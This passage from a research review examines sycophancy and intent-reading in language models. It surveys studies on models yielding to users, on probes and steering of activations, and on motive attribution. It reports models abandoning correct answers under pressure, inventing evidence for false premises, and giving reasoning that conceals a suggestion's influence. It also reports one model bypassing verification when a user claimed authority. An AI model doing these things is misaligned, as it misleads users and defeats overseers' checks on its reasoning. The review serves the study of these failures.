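More recent evidence comes from *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning*, which used math problems that a careful reader should reject because their conditions contradict each other. The paper reports that preference training increased sycophantic failures on such tasks. GPT 5.2 failed this way on 36% of the contradictory problems, or 70% after the researchers excluded problems beyond its ability.

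The best-known case of sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI attributed the problem to training that gave too much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings. This is the company's own diagnosis and not a controlled experiment, but it fits the theory well.

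### Believing a stranger and agreeing with a user

When Barkett and colleagues found that models recognised honest hotel reviews far better than fake ones, they called this pattern sycophantic. But their prompts contained no user opinion for the models to agree with. Truth bias and sycophancy only make different predictions when there is one:

| | User says nothing | User says the review is real | User says the review is fake |
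| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purely truth-biased model | "Honest" | "Honest" | "Honest" |
| Purely sycophantic model | Depends on the review | "Honest" | "Deceptive" |

The prompt warning that the text might be deceptive is the closest thing in their study to the last column. GPT-4.1 accepted nearly every review as truthful, and the warning hardly changed that. If sycophancy were the cause, the warning should have made the model accept fewer reviews. This doesn't rule out sycophancy, because the warning was weaker than a stated opinion, but the asymmetry alone is not evidence for it.

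Barkett and colleagues could still be right that the two tendencies share a cause. Training that rewards agreeing with users might also make models more willing to accept whatever text they are given. To support this, researchers would have to show that the same training increases both tendencies.

### Does a flatterer have to understand people?

Sycophancy seems to require some skill at reading intent, because a model has to work out what users want to hear before it can tell them. On this view, sycophantic models infer intent but misuse what they infer.

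The argument is weak when users state their opinion, because a model can agree with "I think the answer is B" by repeating "B" without inferring what the user wants. It is stronger when users only hint at their wishes.

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied this stronger case in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*. They gave models messages from users and asked what each user probably had in mind. For messages about personal problems, such as posts asking whether the writer had behaved badly, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' answers.

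These assumptions affect how models respond. Cheng and colleagues trained linear probes to detect them in two Llama models, using simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations. They then shifted the activations in the direction a probe had found. Strengthening the assumption that a user wanted emotional support made responses more validating, while strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information made them less so. On trivia questions, the effects were small and inconsistent. Agreeing with a wrong trivia answer may therefore depend much less on how the model reads the user than comforting someone who has behaved badly does.

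Models may also misread what users want. Cheng and colleagues wrote messages that hinted at a wish for reassurance. People who judged what the writer wanted chose reassurance or emotional support 94% of the time. People who imagined sending the message to an AI system expected that kind of response only 58% of the time. Cheng and colleagues argue that models learned from conversations between people and haven't adjusted to users who come to them for information.

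That comparison is flawed because one group reported what the writer wanted, while the other reported what they would expect to get. Someone might want comfort from an AI system without expecting any. In a further test, both groups judged what the writer wanted, and those who believed the message was for an AI again thought the writer wanted information and practical help more than the other group did.

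A sycophantic model might be ignoring the user's intent, reading it correctly but giving it too much weight, or misreading it. To tell these apart, researchers could write prompts in which the user's belief and hope differ, such as "I think this review is fake, but I hope I'm wrong." A model that copies the stated belief would answer "fake", while one that serves the user's hopes would answer "real". In a separate conversation, the researchers could ask the model what the user hopes. If it answers correctly, and its verdicts follow the hope against the evidence in the review, it is inferring the hope correctly but giving it too much weight.

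### Correction or capitulation?

A model is sometimes right to change its answer when a user objects. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested whether seven models give in more readily to users who are right than to users who are wrong. For each model, they chose up to 150 questions that it consistently answered correctly and up to 150 that it consistently answered wrongly. A simulated user then pushed for a different answer without giving reasons. This answer was wrong in the first set and right in the second. The user's wording was the same in both sets apart from the answer and any source cited.

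As with lie detection, d′ measures how well the model tells users who are right from users who are wrong, separately from how readily it gives in. It does this by comparing how often the model concedes to each group. The ranges cover different kinds of pressure, such as claimed expertise and simple repetition.

| Model | Conceded to a wrong user | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro | At most 25% | 1.5–1.8 |
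| Ministral 3 (3B, 8B and 14B) | 53–81% | Below 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55–97% | Below 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96–100% | Too close to the ceiling to estimate |

All the models except the GPT-6 pair accepted at least 79% of the valid corrections, so a test that measured only willingness to accept correction would have made even the models worst at telling valid corrections from invalid ones look good. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) also found that models willing to update their answers aren't necessarily selective about when they do so.

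Users sometimes cited a textbook, which was real when they were right and invented when they were wrong. These citations made five of the seven models more likely to concede and four of them worse at telling whether the user was right, although they should have made this easier, at least for a model that recognised the real books. More forceful wording had little effect, though the GPT-6 models conceded less often to it.

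Basta and colleagues also instructed three of the models to change an answer only for a reason that still held after re-examination. When users claimed expertise, this reduced Llama's concessions to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but also those to right users from 99% to 38%. For GPT-6 Luna, the instruction reduced both kinds of concession without improving the model's ability to distinguish right users from wrong ones.

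A model that gives in to pressure on questions may still resist it in other tasks. In a second experiment, models acted as customer-service agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Llama never made the change without verification in 960 conversations, although it had abandoned nearly every correct answer in the first experiment. Ministral 3B made the change without verification in 58 of 672 conversations, and the user had claimed authority in 45 of those 58. Models can probably resist pressure much more easily when they have a written rule and a system message that settles the matter than when they are answering a difficult exam question.

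### What a flip rate hides

Many studies report only a flip rate, the share of answers that a model changes under pressure. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, examined what this number combines, using about 760,000 replayed conversations with 11 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each replay contained a question, an answer and a comment from the user, followed by a request to answer again. A matching replay left out the comment, so that its effect could be calculated as

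effect = flip rate with the comment − flip rate without it

In one of the 240 moral scenarios, someone pours water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 judged this acceptable in all 21 trial runs. It kept that verdict when asked again, but changed it to "wrong" when the user said fairly confidently that pouring the water was wrong.

How often a model yielded to a user's stated opinion was almost unrelated to how often it yielded to a challenge, in which the user disputed the answer without offering another (the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.01). A stated opinion raised GPT-5 mini's flip rate by 38 percentage points, and a mild challenge raised it by only 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opinion raised it by 13 points and the challenge by 22. If models were simply trying to satisfy a displeased user, both comments should have affected the same models. GPT-5 mini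 seems to change its answer mainly when the user supplies another, which is closer to copying the user's view than to responding to dissatisfaction.

The separation depends partly on how the model has to answer. When Huang and Zhang required "yes" or "no", the correlation rose to 0.65. But pressure also pushed models towards "no" whatever the question. With a measure that this shift couldn't inflate, the correlation was 0.34.

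Both kinds of comment had much larger effects, by nearly 40 points on average, on scenarios where the model's own answers varied between runs. This is partly reasonable, since someone who is unsure has more to learn from another opinion. But uncertainty can't justify the whole effect, because Sonnet 5's answers still shifted by 17.5 points on scenarios where its trial answers had all agreed.

Arithmetic problems showed most clearly that a single flip rate can hide opposite behaviour. When the user gave an opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points, usually after redoing the calculation. Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, mostly accepting the user's objection without any written working.

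### Reasoning can reduce sycophancy and disguise it

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, tested six models on about 3,000 questions with correct answers and about 3,000 without, such as moral dilemmas. The prompt suggested an option different from the one the model had chosen when given no suggestion, and attributed the suggestion to either the user or "a Stanford professor". The table shows how often models switched from a correct answer to the suggested one, without and with step-by-step reasoning.

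| Model | User's view: without / with reasoning | Professor's view: without / with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 5% / 1% | 22% / 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% / 17% | 16% / 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% / 14% | 50% / 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% / 24% | 77% / 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% / 8% | 84% / 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 25% | 51% / 18% |

Reasoning helped every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which followed the user twice as often when it reasoned. Claude's result is unlikely to be random variation, because the model switched to an option nobody had suggested only about 4% of the time. Llama's improvement is less impressive than it looks. With reasoning, it chose a third option in 31% to 37% of cases, so some of the answers that no longer count as sycophantic may still be wrong.

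The professor's influence isn't clearly sycophancy, because the professor isn't the user and a professor's view is normally better evidence than a stranger's. Models seem to be weighing a speaker's claimed knowledge, but they often give it far too much weight, even though anyone can make such a claim. On questions without a correct answer, o3-mini with reasoning adopted the professor's view in 71% of the cases that Feng and colleagues classified, and the user's in 13%.

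When models did follow the suggestion, their reasoning often did not show why. On questions with a correct answer, it typically supported another option, or none, and then ended abruptly with the suggested one. Less often, the models made up facts or miscalculated. On subjective questions, they listed only the advantages of the suggested option. The reasoning was otherwise similar in length, vocabulary and tone to what the models wrote without a suggestion, so a reader would have trouble spotting the influence.

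Feng and colleagues call such reasoning deceptive, which may be too strong. The models whose reasoning they classified have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and models that small also contradict themselves without any pressure from a user. Reasoning that reached the right answer usually didn't mention the suggestion either, so leaving it out is weak evidence of whether it had any effect.

### Questions that assume a falsehood

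Users also convey opinions by taking them for granted. "Why does this herb cure cancer?" presupposes that it does. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into prompts with five levels of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations supporting the claim.

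Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but models with reasoning still failed to reject 26% to 42% of the false claims, and 37% to 70% for the strongest prompts. Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest that models treat agreement as what the user wants.

That explanation can't cover all of the failures. The averages include neutral questions, where a wrong answer could come from ignorance. And when a user demands a supporting article, a model that writes one has read the request correctly. It is doing much the same as the participants who argued for claims about camels that they didn't believe. The harm is that the reader may take the article for the model's honest assessment.

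Some of the benefit of reasoning also comes from models agreeing less often with claims, whether true or false. With reasoning, Qwen 3 8B's accuracy rose from 55% to 67% on false claims but fell from 77% to 70% on true ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, improved on both, from 72% to 73% on false claims and from 70% to 83% on true ones.

One analysis covered 240 responses in which two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B, supported false claims. The models' reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57% of them and left out contrary evidence or otherwise misrepresented the facts in 43%. About 12% involved invented evidence, nearly always when the user had asked for an article.

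Warnings can make models too suspicious of users, as they did with hotel reviews. In *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added precautionary prompts, which raised models' accuracy to 80% on cancer patients' questions that contained false assumptions. But the same approach led models to find false assumptions in 41% of questions that physicians had confirmed contained none.

*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found that telling models not to be sycophantic often failed, leaving some unchanged and making others worse. Showing models how to reason about the question without the user's assumption nearly removed sycophancy in most of them. Claude Haiku, which already tended to answer against the user, did so even more.

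### A user's opinion about somebody else's text

Sycophancy matters for critical reading if a user's opinion changes how a model interprets a third party. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, comes closest to testing whether it does. Six models judged 200 of the hotel reviews that Barkett and colleagues also used. In some runs, the user then disagreed with the verdict, whatever it was, and asked the model to reconsider. These challenges imitate scaffolding, the rounds of feedback and revision that people build around models to make them work as agents.

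Jittham reports that models reversed 15.5% to 34% of their verdicts when the user disagreed, compared with 4% to 11% when the user only asked "Are you sure?" Accuracy fell in all six models, by an average of 6.3 points. This appears to be direct evidence that users' opinions make models worse at judging other people's honesty.

The published figures contradict each other. GPT-4.1 called 15 reviews deceptive at first and 7 after the user disagreed, so at most 22 of its verdicts can have changed, but the reported rate implies that 31 did. Across the six models, 19.4% of verdicts reportedly went from right to wrong and about 6% from wrong to right, which would lower accuracy by about 13 points, twice the reported drop. The reported 12.8-point rise in truth bias also doesn't match the results for individual models, which average 11.2.

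Truth bias is also a poor measure of sycophancy here. The user opposed both "deceptive" and "truthful" verdicts, so a model that gave in would switch verdicts in both directions. Truth bias also rose by 2.5 to 7.5 points when models listed reasons for and against their own verdict and the user expressed no opinion. Extra rounds may make models more likely to answer "truthful" for reasons other than sycophancy.

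Feng and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Their subjective questions included 696 about whether someone else's argument was sound or flawed, but their main results combine these with moral dilemmas and survey questions. Suggested answers clearly changed models' choices in these combined results, so they probably also affected how models judged the arguments.

Sycophancy may depend on how a user phrases a request. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found almost none in GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when prompts expressed a view as a question rather than a statement. Someone who wants an independent reading of a review may therefore do better to ask whether it is sincere without mentioning any suspicion.

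None of these experiments tests whether a user's opinion changes how a model interprets what a writer meant, but a story like the one about Amy the opera singer could be used to test this. Researchers could keep the story fixed and have the user say that Amy was joking, say that she was lying, or give no opinion. They would then ask the model whether she was joking or lying and, in separate conversations with the same user comment, what she believed and what she wanted her listener to believe. If all the answers shifted towards the user's view when the story clearly contradicted it, sycophancy would be distorting the model's interpretation of Amy. If only the answer about joking or lying shifted, the model would still be interpreting her correctly but giving the user an answer that didn't match its interpretation.

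## Do models' internal states register motives that their answers leave out?

When a model leaves out one of a person's motives, it may have failed to infer the motive, or it may have inferred it without mentioning it. Researchers can't tell which from the answer alone, so they examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text.

### The same verdict, different motives

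*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) uses a story about a physician, Dr Bauer, who learns that his colleague Dr Schmitt has billed a health insurer for services she never provided. Depending on the version, Bauer keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper.

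In earlier research, two groups of 125 and 742 people had rated Bauer's character and motives from 1 to 6. Wu and Dreher put the same questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions about motives covered duty, concern for others, self-interest and malice (a wish to harm or humiliate others).

The models mostly ranked Bauer's character across the four versions as people did. Their average ratings correlated with the smaller group's at 0.90 to 0.95, though a correlation over only four averages can miss large differences. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, reached 0.92 while rating Bauer's character almost the same whether he kept quiet (4.09) or went to the newspaper (4.08).

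The motives were a different matter. The table shows how much the average rating changed when Bauer reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet.

| | People | Five models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Concern for others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Malice | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People rated a Bauer who reported as no more concerned for others than one who kept quiet, and somewhat more malicious. Every model rated the one who reported as more concerned for others, and no model's malice rating rose as much as people's did. Averaged over all versions, the models' ratings were 1.13 points above people's for concern and 0.70 above for duty, but 0.91 below for self-interest and 1.07 below for malice.

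A follow-up, *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026), found a similar profile in Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. When Bauer reported, all four models rated him higher than people did on concern for others and lower on self-interest and malice. Their duty ratings were clearly higher than people's only when he went to the newspaper.

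Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight Google model that Wu and Shi also tested, rated a silent Bauer lower than people did on all four motives, including the two good ones, so the pattern isn't simply a tendency to rate everyone favorably.

Models might infer malice but leave it out of their answers because tuning taught them not to accuse someone who reports fraud, or they might not infer malice at all. Similarly, the extra duty and concern could be part of how a model interprets Bauer, or the model could add them only when it answers.

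### How probes and steering work

Linear probes, the simple classifiers that Cheng and colleagues used to study sycophancy, can also look for motives. To build one for malice, researchers run the model on texts that state a malicious motive and texts that don't, and record the activations h. They then find weights w and a constant b that make the following score high for the first group and low for the second:

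score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Researchers test the probe on texts it wasn't trained on. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen text with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Shifting the activations, as Cheng and colleagues also did, is called steering. Researchers choose a direction d and add some multiple of it:

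h′ = h + αd

Often d is the average activation for texts with the property minus the average for texts without it.

A successful probe shows that the property can be predicted from information in the model's activations. It doesn't show that the model uses that information, and *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) notes that whether it does remains contested. The probe may also have detected something that only correlates with the property.

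In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate rhetorical questions from sincere requests for information. Probes trained on tweets also worked on Reddit comments, and vice versa, with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8. But when different probes ranked the same texts, their lists of the most rhetorical ones often shared less than 20% of their combined entries. Some probes had picked up an argumentative stance running through a passage, while others had picked up the grammar of the question.

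Steering is better evidence of use because it intervenes in the computation. However, the best direction for detecting a property is often a poor one for changing it. Suppose an activation consists of two unrelated numbers:

| | First number | Second number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average difference between malicious and other texts | 2 | 0.2 |
| Variance within each group | 4 | 0.01 |
| Best probe weight (difference ÷ variance) | 0.5 | 20 |

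The probe relies mainly on the second number because that number varies little within each group. But malicious texts differ from the others mostly in the first number, which steering along the probe's direction would barely change. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested three models and found that steering favoured directions closer to the average difference than probing did in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

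### Two readings from the same token

Wu and Shi used probes to look for motives that seemed to be missing from Gemma's ratings. In each prompt, they asked Gemma to answer as a person of a certain age and gender, told it the story, and gave it one statement to rate, such as "Dr Bauer wanted to harm others." They took two readings at the position just before Gemma's rating.

The expressed reading is Gemma's expected rating, calculated from the probabilities it gave to the six possible ratings. If it gave 70% to "1" and 30% to "2", for example, its expected rating would be 1.3. The internal reading comes from a probe for the motive in the statement.

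Wu and Shi trained the probes on 70 everyday events, each written with four different motives. In one, Tom tells his landlord that the tenant upstairs keeps a dog, which the lease forbids. Depending on the version, he believes in following rules, worries about the dog, wants the tenant's larger flat, or wants to get the tenant into trouble after an argument. The background and the action stay the same, so a probe can't succeed by recognising the topic.

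To compare the readings, Wu and Shi put both on one scale:

reading = (score for Bauer − average for the opposite motive) ÷ (average for the stated motive − average for the opposite motive)

A reading of 1 matches texts that state the motive outright, and a reading of 0 matches texts that state its opposite. The researchers treated duty as the opposite of malice, and concern for others as the opposite of self-interest. The results below are for two of the versions in which Bauer reports the fraud.

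| Motive | Told the hospital: internal / expressed | Told the authorities: internal / expressed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty | 0.69 / 1.18 | 0.66 / 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 / 0.79 | 0.08 / 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 / −0.15 | −0.15 / −0.17 |
| Malice | 0.10 / −0.02 | 0.16 / 0.01 |

Duty and concern for others were much stronger in the ratings than in the activations. Self-interest and malice were weak in both. Wu and Shi conclude that Gemma's answers overstate good motives but don't omit bad ones. When Bauer went to the newspaper, malice rose to 0.53 in the activations and 0.46 in the ratings, so both measures can detect it.

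The evidence against hidden malice is good but not conclusive. For the version in which Bauer tells the hospital, the difference between the two readings of malice is −0.12, with a published 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.06. The estimate lies at the very edge of its interval, which is a warning sign because it means that the resampled data used to build the interval nearly always gave a higher figure than the original data. Another standard method, which reflects the interval around the estimate, would give −0.30 to −0.12 and so exclude zero. A difference of 0.12 corresponds to about 0.3 points on the six-point scale, while Gemma's malice ratings were 0.47 to 0.97 points below people's. Gemma may therefore register a little more malice than its ratings show, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap.

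### Could the probes have missed something?

Wu and Shi checked the probes by adding sentences to the story. When they added an explicit statement that Bauer wanted to harm Schmitt, the internal reading of malice rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. When they added only a reason for him to resent her, the internal reading rose by 0.24 and the expressed reading by 0.20. The malice probe evidently detects both stated and implied malice.

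The probe for self-interest did worse. A sentence about Bauer and Schmitt competing for the same position raised the expressed reading of self-interest by 0.50 but the internal one by only 0.03. Gemma must have represented the rivalry internally, since its rating changed, but the probe mostly failed to detect it. The low internal reading is therefore weak evidence that Gemma doesn't infer self-interest.

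The same problem could explain some of the apparent exaggeration of concern for others. A sentence about patients at risk raised the expressed reading by 0.27 and the internal one by 0.13. If the probe is poor at detecting concern that the story only implies, the 0.05 in the table may underestimate how much concern Gemma represents.

The duty result is more secure. The internal reading was already 0.69 when Bauer told the hospital, and rose to between 0.84 and 0.92 when the story gave duty as his motive. But the two measures may not capture quite the same thing. One of the duty statements is that Bauer "wanted to do the right thing", and reporting fraud is more clearly right than reporting a neighbour's dog. Gemma could therefore agree more strongly without overstating how much duty motivated him.

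### Motives that the model volunteers

Rating questions mention malice directly, so Wu and Shi also tested whether Gemma would bring it up unprompted. They used a similar story about Stephan, an insurance employee whose colleagues have given customers misleading advice. In an earlier study, 201 people had explained his behaviour in their own words. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version of the story. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then classified all the answers without being told which came from people.

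Gemma can name malice, but it rarely did so unless the text gave Stephan a motive. Depending on the version, 8.5% to 16.3% of people named malice, compared with 0% to 1% of Gemma's completions. Adding a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge raised Gemma's figure to between 55% and 93%, while adding one of similar length about him moving an armchair left it at 0% to 7%.

Wu and Shi kept only the first sentence of each completion, which left less room for secondary motives. People's answers named an average of 1.5 of the four motives across the four versions, and Gemma's named 1.0. That difference is far too small to explain why malice was almost absent from Gemma's answers.

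Gemma's free answers don't overemphasize duty the way its ratings do. When Stephan reported the problem inside the company or to the regulator, 72% to 74% of people named duty, but only 35% of Gemma's completions did. Gemma may therefore overemphasize duty only when asked to agree or disagree with a flattering statement.

### Adding malice to the activations

Wu and Shi then steered Gemma using the average difference between texts that state a motive and texts that state its opposite. Adding 0.88 of the malice difference raised Gemma's average malice rating to the human level, and adding 0.92 of the self-interest difference did the same for self-interest. Shifting in the opposite direction smoothly lowered the rating for concern for others to the human level. The duty rating hardly moved until the shift reached 0.8, and then fell steeply.

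Adding malice also affected other motives. It brought self-interest almost to people's level, and raised concern for others from 0.53 to 0.78 points above people's level. Wu and Shi describe the shifts as moving good or bad motives together, but on a simple scale from good to bad, concern for others wouldn't rise along with malice.

The experiment shows that Gemma's ratings respond to this direction, but not that Gemma had already represented Bauer as malicious. A shift of 0.88 adds most of the difference between stories about malicious people and stories about dutiful ones, which is a bit like telling Gemma that Bauer was malicious. When Wu and Shi tried the malice probe's own direction, small shifts had almost no effect and large ones stopped Gemma from producing a number.

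The comparison with the base model did not show whether tuning caused the difference. The base model's ratings barely distinguished texts that stated a motive from texts that stated its opposite. Their average ratings differed by at most 0.50 points, compared with at least 2.32 in the tuned model, and dividing by such a small gap magnifies any error in the expressed reading. The malice probe also passed Wu and Shi's checks at only two of the base model's layers, and the probes for concern and self-interest passed at none.

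These internal results come from one model with 12 billion parameters. Wu and Shi had no access to Claude's activations, so Claude's similar ratings could have a different cause. They repeated the main experiment with 200 new simulated respondents per version and got nearly identical numbers, but only the respondents' details changed, and those details had little effect on the ratings. A linear probe can also miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

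### Who is right about Dr Bauer?

Bauer is fictional and the original story gives no reason for what he does, so nobody can be right or wrong about his motives. People's ratings are therefore only a benchmark here, since they are observer labels with no author label to check them against.

Whether a model is wrong to judge motives differently from people depends on what it is used for. Researchers who use models in place of survey participants want to predict what people would say, so for them Gemma's low malice ratings are a mistake. Someone who asks a model to assess a real complaint wants to know why the person complained. People might be too suspicious of whistleblowers, or models too trusting, and these studies can't establish which. Wu and Shi point out that clinicians associate seeing too much hostile intent with aggression in children and with paranoia, so attributing more malice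 isn't necessarily more perceptive.

The same caution applies to the word "exaggerate". When Bauer told the hospital, Gemma's duty ratings went well beyond the internal reading but were within 0.08 points of people's. If people's ratings are the standard, the difference made Gemma's answer more accurate, and without that standard there is no reason to treat the internal reading as more accurate than the rating.

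Gemma tends not to name malice without a reason, which is a sensible default for judging strangers. The default is risky when people have an interest in hiding their motives, since a malicious person will rarely mention the grudge. To measure the harm, researchers would need cases where other evidence, such as private messages, reveals the motive, but the model is given only what an outsider would see.

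### When a model registers an intention and ignores it

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, did find information about intent in models' internal states. The study used messages in which someone shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse. The final words were the same each time, but an earlier sentence showed whether the sender wanted appreciation or criticism. In all six models tested, from 3 to 14 billion parameters, a probe could tell the two apart perfectly, even with phrasings it hadn't seen in training. A classifier that only counted words did no better than chance.

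When the sender wanted appreciation, three of the six models still offered feedback in 35% to 43% of their replies. Steering cut this to between 2% and 15%. In Qwen2.5 3B, steering worked about as well as an explicit instruction, although at full strength it could override a sender's request for criticism.

Kwon's results don't contradict Wu and Shi's, because the models had different tasks. Gemma had to rate a motive named in the prompt, while Kwon's models only had to reply and weren't asked what the sender wanted. A model could answer that question correctly and still offer feedback by default, much as the agents in an earlier section recognised bad advice and followed it.

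The two studies also differ on how to steer. For Qwen2.5 3B, steering with the average difference at the layer where the probe worked best had no useful effect, but steering with the probe's own direction at a later layer worked. Kwon didn't test whether the change of direction or the change of layer was responsible for the success. A failed steering experiment is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a property, because another direction or layer might have worked.

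### Beliefs that a character holds

A model's internal states can also contain information about a character's belief when its answer is wrong. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) probed Mistral-7B with stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a jug with oat milk. A coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. One set of probes predicted whether a statement about the milk was true, and another predicted whether Noor would believe it.

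Many parts of the model carried information about the truth. Far fewer carried information about a character's belief, but the best probes for it were more than 80% accurate. Yet Mistral answered only 33% of questions about false beliefs correctly. Steering it towards "the character believes this, but it is false" raised that to 66% but lowered its accuracy on true beliefs from 95% to 85%. Steering along a random direction changed little, as did steering along the direction from a probe for the character's belief alone.

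Later work has tried to find how models keep belief and fact apart. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They copied small parts of a model's activations from one text to another and checked how the answer changed:

- One part holds the colour. Copying it from a text about a red cup turns the answer "blue" into "red", whether the question is about Anna's belief or the real cup.
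- Another part selects whose version to report. Copying it makes the model answer with the real colour instead of the believed one, or the reverse, without bringing in a colour from the other text.

This suggests one explanation for the errors on KaBLE, where models asked about a user's belief answered with the facts. The models may have retained both the belief and the facts but selected the wrong one to report. Steele and colleagues didn't test questions of that kind.

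The mechanism models use to track beliefs may not be specific to minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) compared three kinds of record that can go out of date: the belief of a character who misses a change, a photograph taken before the change, and a copy of a list in Python code. They measured how much each of the 1,920 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) in Qwen2.5-14B affected the answer. The patterns were similar for all three, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.87. A steering direction derived from photographs changed answers about beliefs as much as one derived from beliefs did.

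A general mechanism can still give correct answers about beliefs, but it would help much less with motives. In these stories, a character's beliefs follow from what they saw, whereas nothing Bauer saw determines why he called the newspaper.

### Truth is not sincerity

Researchers have also found "truth directions", along which a model's activations for true and false statements differ. These directions concern whether a statement is correct, not whether its speaker is sincere. A perfect probe for them would mark Amy's "Tonight we gave a superb performance" as false whether she was joking, lying or honestly mistaken about the show.

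Truth probes are limited even as measures of truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France." In some early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes classified similar statements almost perfectly but got nearly all negated ones wrong, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." They may have learned whether the city and country belong together. Probes from the middle layers handled negation but still failed when the model had to count how many cities in a longer list were in a given country. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, which is close to plausibility.

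The difference between truth and sincerity also matters when the speaker is the model. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on one kind of truth, such as facts about the world or about fictional characters, generally worked on other kinds. But the probes were close to chance (AUROC about 0.55) at detecting what Ying and colleagues call sycophantic lying, in which Llama 3.3 70B dropped its original answer for one preferred by a user claiming expertise. Some of these answers may not have been lies. If the claimed expertise persuaded the model, its activations might not mark the new answer as false.

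The probes also failed when the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person. In this test, Ying and colleagues counted true statements as deceptive because the user expected false ones. A probe would therefore get every case backwards if it tracked only truth, but every case right if it tracked only whether the model was doing what the user expected.

A probe trained on all these kinds of statement together did well on each, so the activations contain a common signal. But steering Llama 3.1 8B along such a general direction made it slightly worse at preferring correct answers to factual questions, while most directions for a single kind of truth made it slightly better. The general direction may be useful for detecting false statements without being what the model uses to avoid them.

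## Does instruction and preference training help or harm the reading of intent?

Nearly all the models in the preceding sections had gone through instruction tuning and preference training, so their mistakes can't show what that training did. It is more useful to test the same model before and after each stage than to compare it with another company's base model, which would also differ in size, age and pretraining data. Velutharambath and colleagues didn't make this before-and-after comparison when they proposed that alignment training leads models to judge plausibility. Wu and Shi tried it with Gemma, but the base version's ratings barely distinguished one motive from another.

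### A yes-or-no test

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) provided the first systematic evidence. Its test has 600 short exchanges. In one, Esther invites Juan to a party and he replies, "I have to work." The model passes this item if it gives the exchange a higher probability when it ends with "which means no" than when it ends with "which means yes". A base model can do this without following an instruction, so the test is fairer to base models than a direct question would be.

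Ruis and colleagues sorted models into four groups. The table gives the range of accuracies in each.

| Models | No examples in the prompt | Five examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base models | 51–61% | 53–69% |
| Tuned on dialogue | 53% | 53% |
| Tuned with one instruction per dataset | 56–61% | 47–62% |
| Tuned with a new instruction for each example | 60–82% | 74–82% |

People averaged 86.2%. GPT-4, the best model, reached 86.5% when the examples in its prompt also showed step-by-step reasoning.

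The last group did much better than the others, but most of its models came from OpenAI, which hadn't published how it trained them. Their advantage could have come from preference training or better pretraining. The only pair in the study that isolates tuning is a Cohere base model and the "command" model that Cohere made from it by instruction tuning. With no examples, the two scored about the same, 58.5% for the base model and 60.2% for the tuned one. With one example, the tuned model scored 72.8% to the base model's 63.0%, and with five, 75.4% to 65.1%.

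The examples seem mainly to have shown the tuned model what form its answer should take, because examples with random labels worked just as well. So tuning added about ten points here once the prompt had made the format clear.

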